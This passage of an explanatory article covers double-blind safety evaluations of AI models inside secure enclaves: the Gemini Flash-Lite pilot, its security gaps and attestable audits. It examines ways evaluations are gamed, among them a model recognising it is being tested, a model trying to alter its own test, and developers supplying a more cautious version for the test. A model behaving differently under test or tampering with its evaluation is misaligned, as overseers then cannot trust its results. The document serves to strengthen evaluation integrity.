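2. The developer uploads the model and the code that runs it. The evaluator uploads the questions and its own code. Each may black out the secret parts of its code.
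3. A program checks that the blacked-out parts use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.
4. Each party reviews the code it can see. Nothing runs until both have approved.
5. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to whichever party, or both, they agreed on beforehand.

The result can be a single score or every response. A developer who receives the result can still learn something about the questions from repeated scores, as with any hidden test.

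### The Gemini pilot

In August 2026, Google DeepMind and its partners reported the first double-blind evaluations of a leading developer's proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested it with prompts from AILuminate's reserve that no model had processed. The prompts covered topics such as weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second evaluation, using its own private prompts to see whether the model would produce content harmful in Singapore's context.

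Google saw neither the prompts nor the responses, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* by OpenMined, the non-profit that developed the software for coordinating the two sides. In an earlier trial in 2024, Anthropic and UK AISI used only public material (the old model GPT-2 and part of a biology dataset), so neither had any secrets at risk.

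AVERI decrypted and graded the responses from its own test and gave Google a confidential report, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Nobody published a safety score, so the public learned only about the method. The method doesn't require withholding the score, and a future evaluator could insist on publishing it. AVERI took no payment for the work. MINT Research adds that AVERI refuses cash from leading AI developers but accepts free use of models from several of them, including Google DeepMind.

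Trask and colleagues acknowledge three gaps in the protection:

- AVERI couldn't inspect all the code. To make that possible, Google would have had to run the model using only open-source components, which was too much work for the pilot. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
- Outsiders can't reproduce the enclave's operating system exactly. Its source code is public, but each build includes private signing keys, so nobody else can produce a file with the same fingerprint.
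- Google's own services sign and verify the attestation report.

Google's role in attestation is the most serious of these. An enclave is secure as long as the data-centre operator and the chip manufacturer don't work together against the user. Normally the operator has little interest in the user's data. In the pilot, Google was both the operator and the developer that wasn't supposed to see the prompts, and AVERI had to rely on Google's services to confirm what was running.

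Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) say in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". That is too strong, given the gaps. To see the prompts, Google would probably have had to bypass its own protections deliberately, although a forgotten logging routine in the uninspected code might also have leaked them. The pilot still protected against accidental contamination much better than an ordinary API does. An evaluator that also fears deliberate cheating could ask to use another company's data centre, if the developer is willing to send its encrypted weights there.

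Larger models will be harder to test this way. Flash-Lite fits on a single graphics processor, while leading models need many, and the connections between those processors also have to be encrypted. Trask and colleagues estimate that the extra computing needed is less than 5%, based on measurements by the chip company Nvidia. They found that legal agreements and code review were the main obstacles.

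Enclaves already protect some commercial AI services, and these have had problems. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a campaign in which HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who tried to use them. OpenRouter, which passes prompts on to many providers, then disconnected three of them, apparently including Phala, which runs models only in enclaves. This doesn't show that anyone broke into an enclave, since a prompt can leak before it gets there. Evaluators could copy Moore's method by putting the password to a decoy server in a few test items. If someone later tried the password, the evaluators would know that those items had leaked.

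### What a double-blind test leaves open

| Way of gaming | Does double-blind evaluation stop it? |
|---|---|
| The developer logs the items and trains on them | Yes, if the enclave and any uninspected code work as intended |
| The developer tests many versions and reports the best | Only if the evaluator publishes every result |
| The model recognises the test | No |
| The developer submits a specially cautious version | No |

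A model in an enclave reads the same text as it would anywhere else, so an implausible scenario reveals the test just as easily. But enclaves could help outside evaluators study this problem by letting them run approved code on a model's internal activations and receive only the findings.

An agent in an enclave can't search the internet for answers if the approved code blocks outside connections. The evaluator then has to put any websites the agent needs inside the enclave. Trask and colleagues also speculate that an enclave could stop a model that tried to alter its own test, because the software would no longer match its fingerprint. But they describe the chip as taking the fingerprint when the software loads, so catching a later change would require another check.

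A developer knows that any model it puts in the enclave is about to be tested, so it could write the blacked-out code to make the model refuse more requests there than in normal use. Volkswagen did something similar with software that reduced its cars' emissions during laboratory tests. The check on blacked-out code establishes only that the code can't send data out, so customers could still get different code. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a developer could also swap versions between a test and the release. They suggest giving each version an identifier that reveals nothing else about it, but this helps only if someone can verify that the identifier belongs to the model in use.

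*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes running the test in an enclave, which then publishes a signed statement linking the fingerprints of the model, the test code and the questions to the result. The developer later runs the public version in an enclave that loads only a model with the same fingerprint. Users can then confirm that the model answering them is the one that got the published result.

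The prototype was slow and expensive. It ran a small, compressed version of Llama 3.1 in an enclave without a GPU, where 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect GPUs that support enclaves to reduce the extra cost to about a factor of five, and judging by Nvidia's figure, it could be much lower. Developers may object more to the loss of flexibility, because changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, so every update would need a new test. The fingerprint should also cover the instructions and filters around the model, since these affect how safely it behaves.

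Both sides still have to trust the maker of the enclave hardware. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating a test on enclaves from several makers, so that people who distrust one maker can rely on another. But every enclave needs its own copy of the weights and the questions, and a flaw in any enclave could expose them. An institute might use enclaves from several makers when it expects people to dispute a result, but from only one when a leak of the questions would be dangerous.
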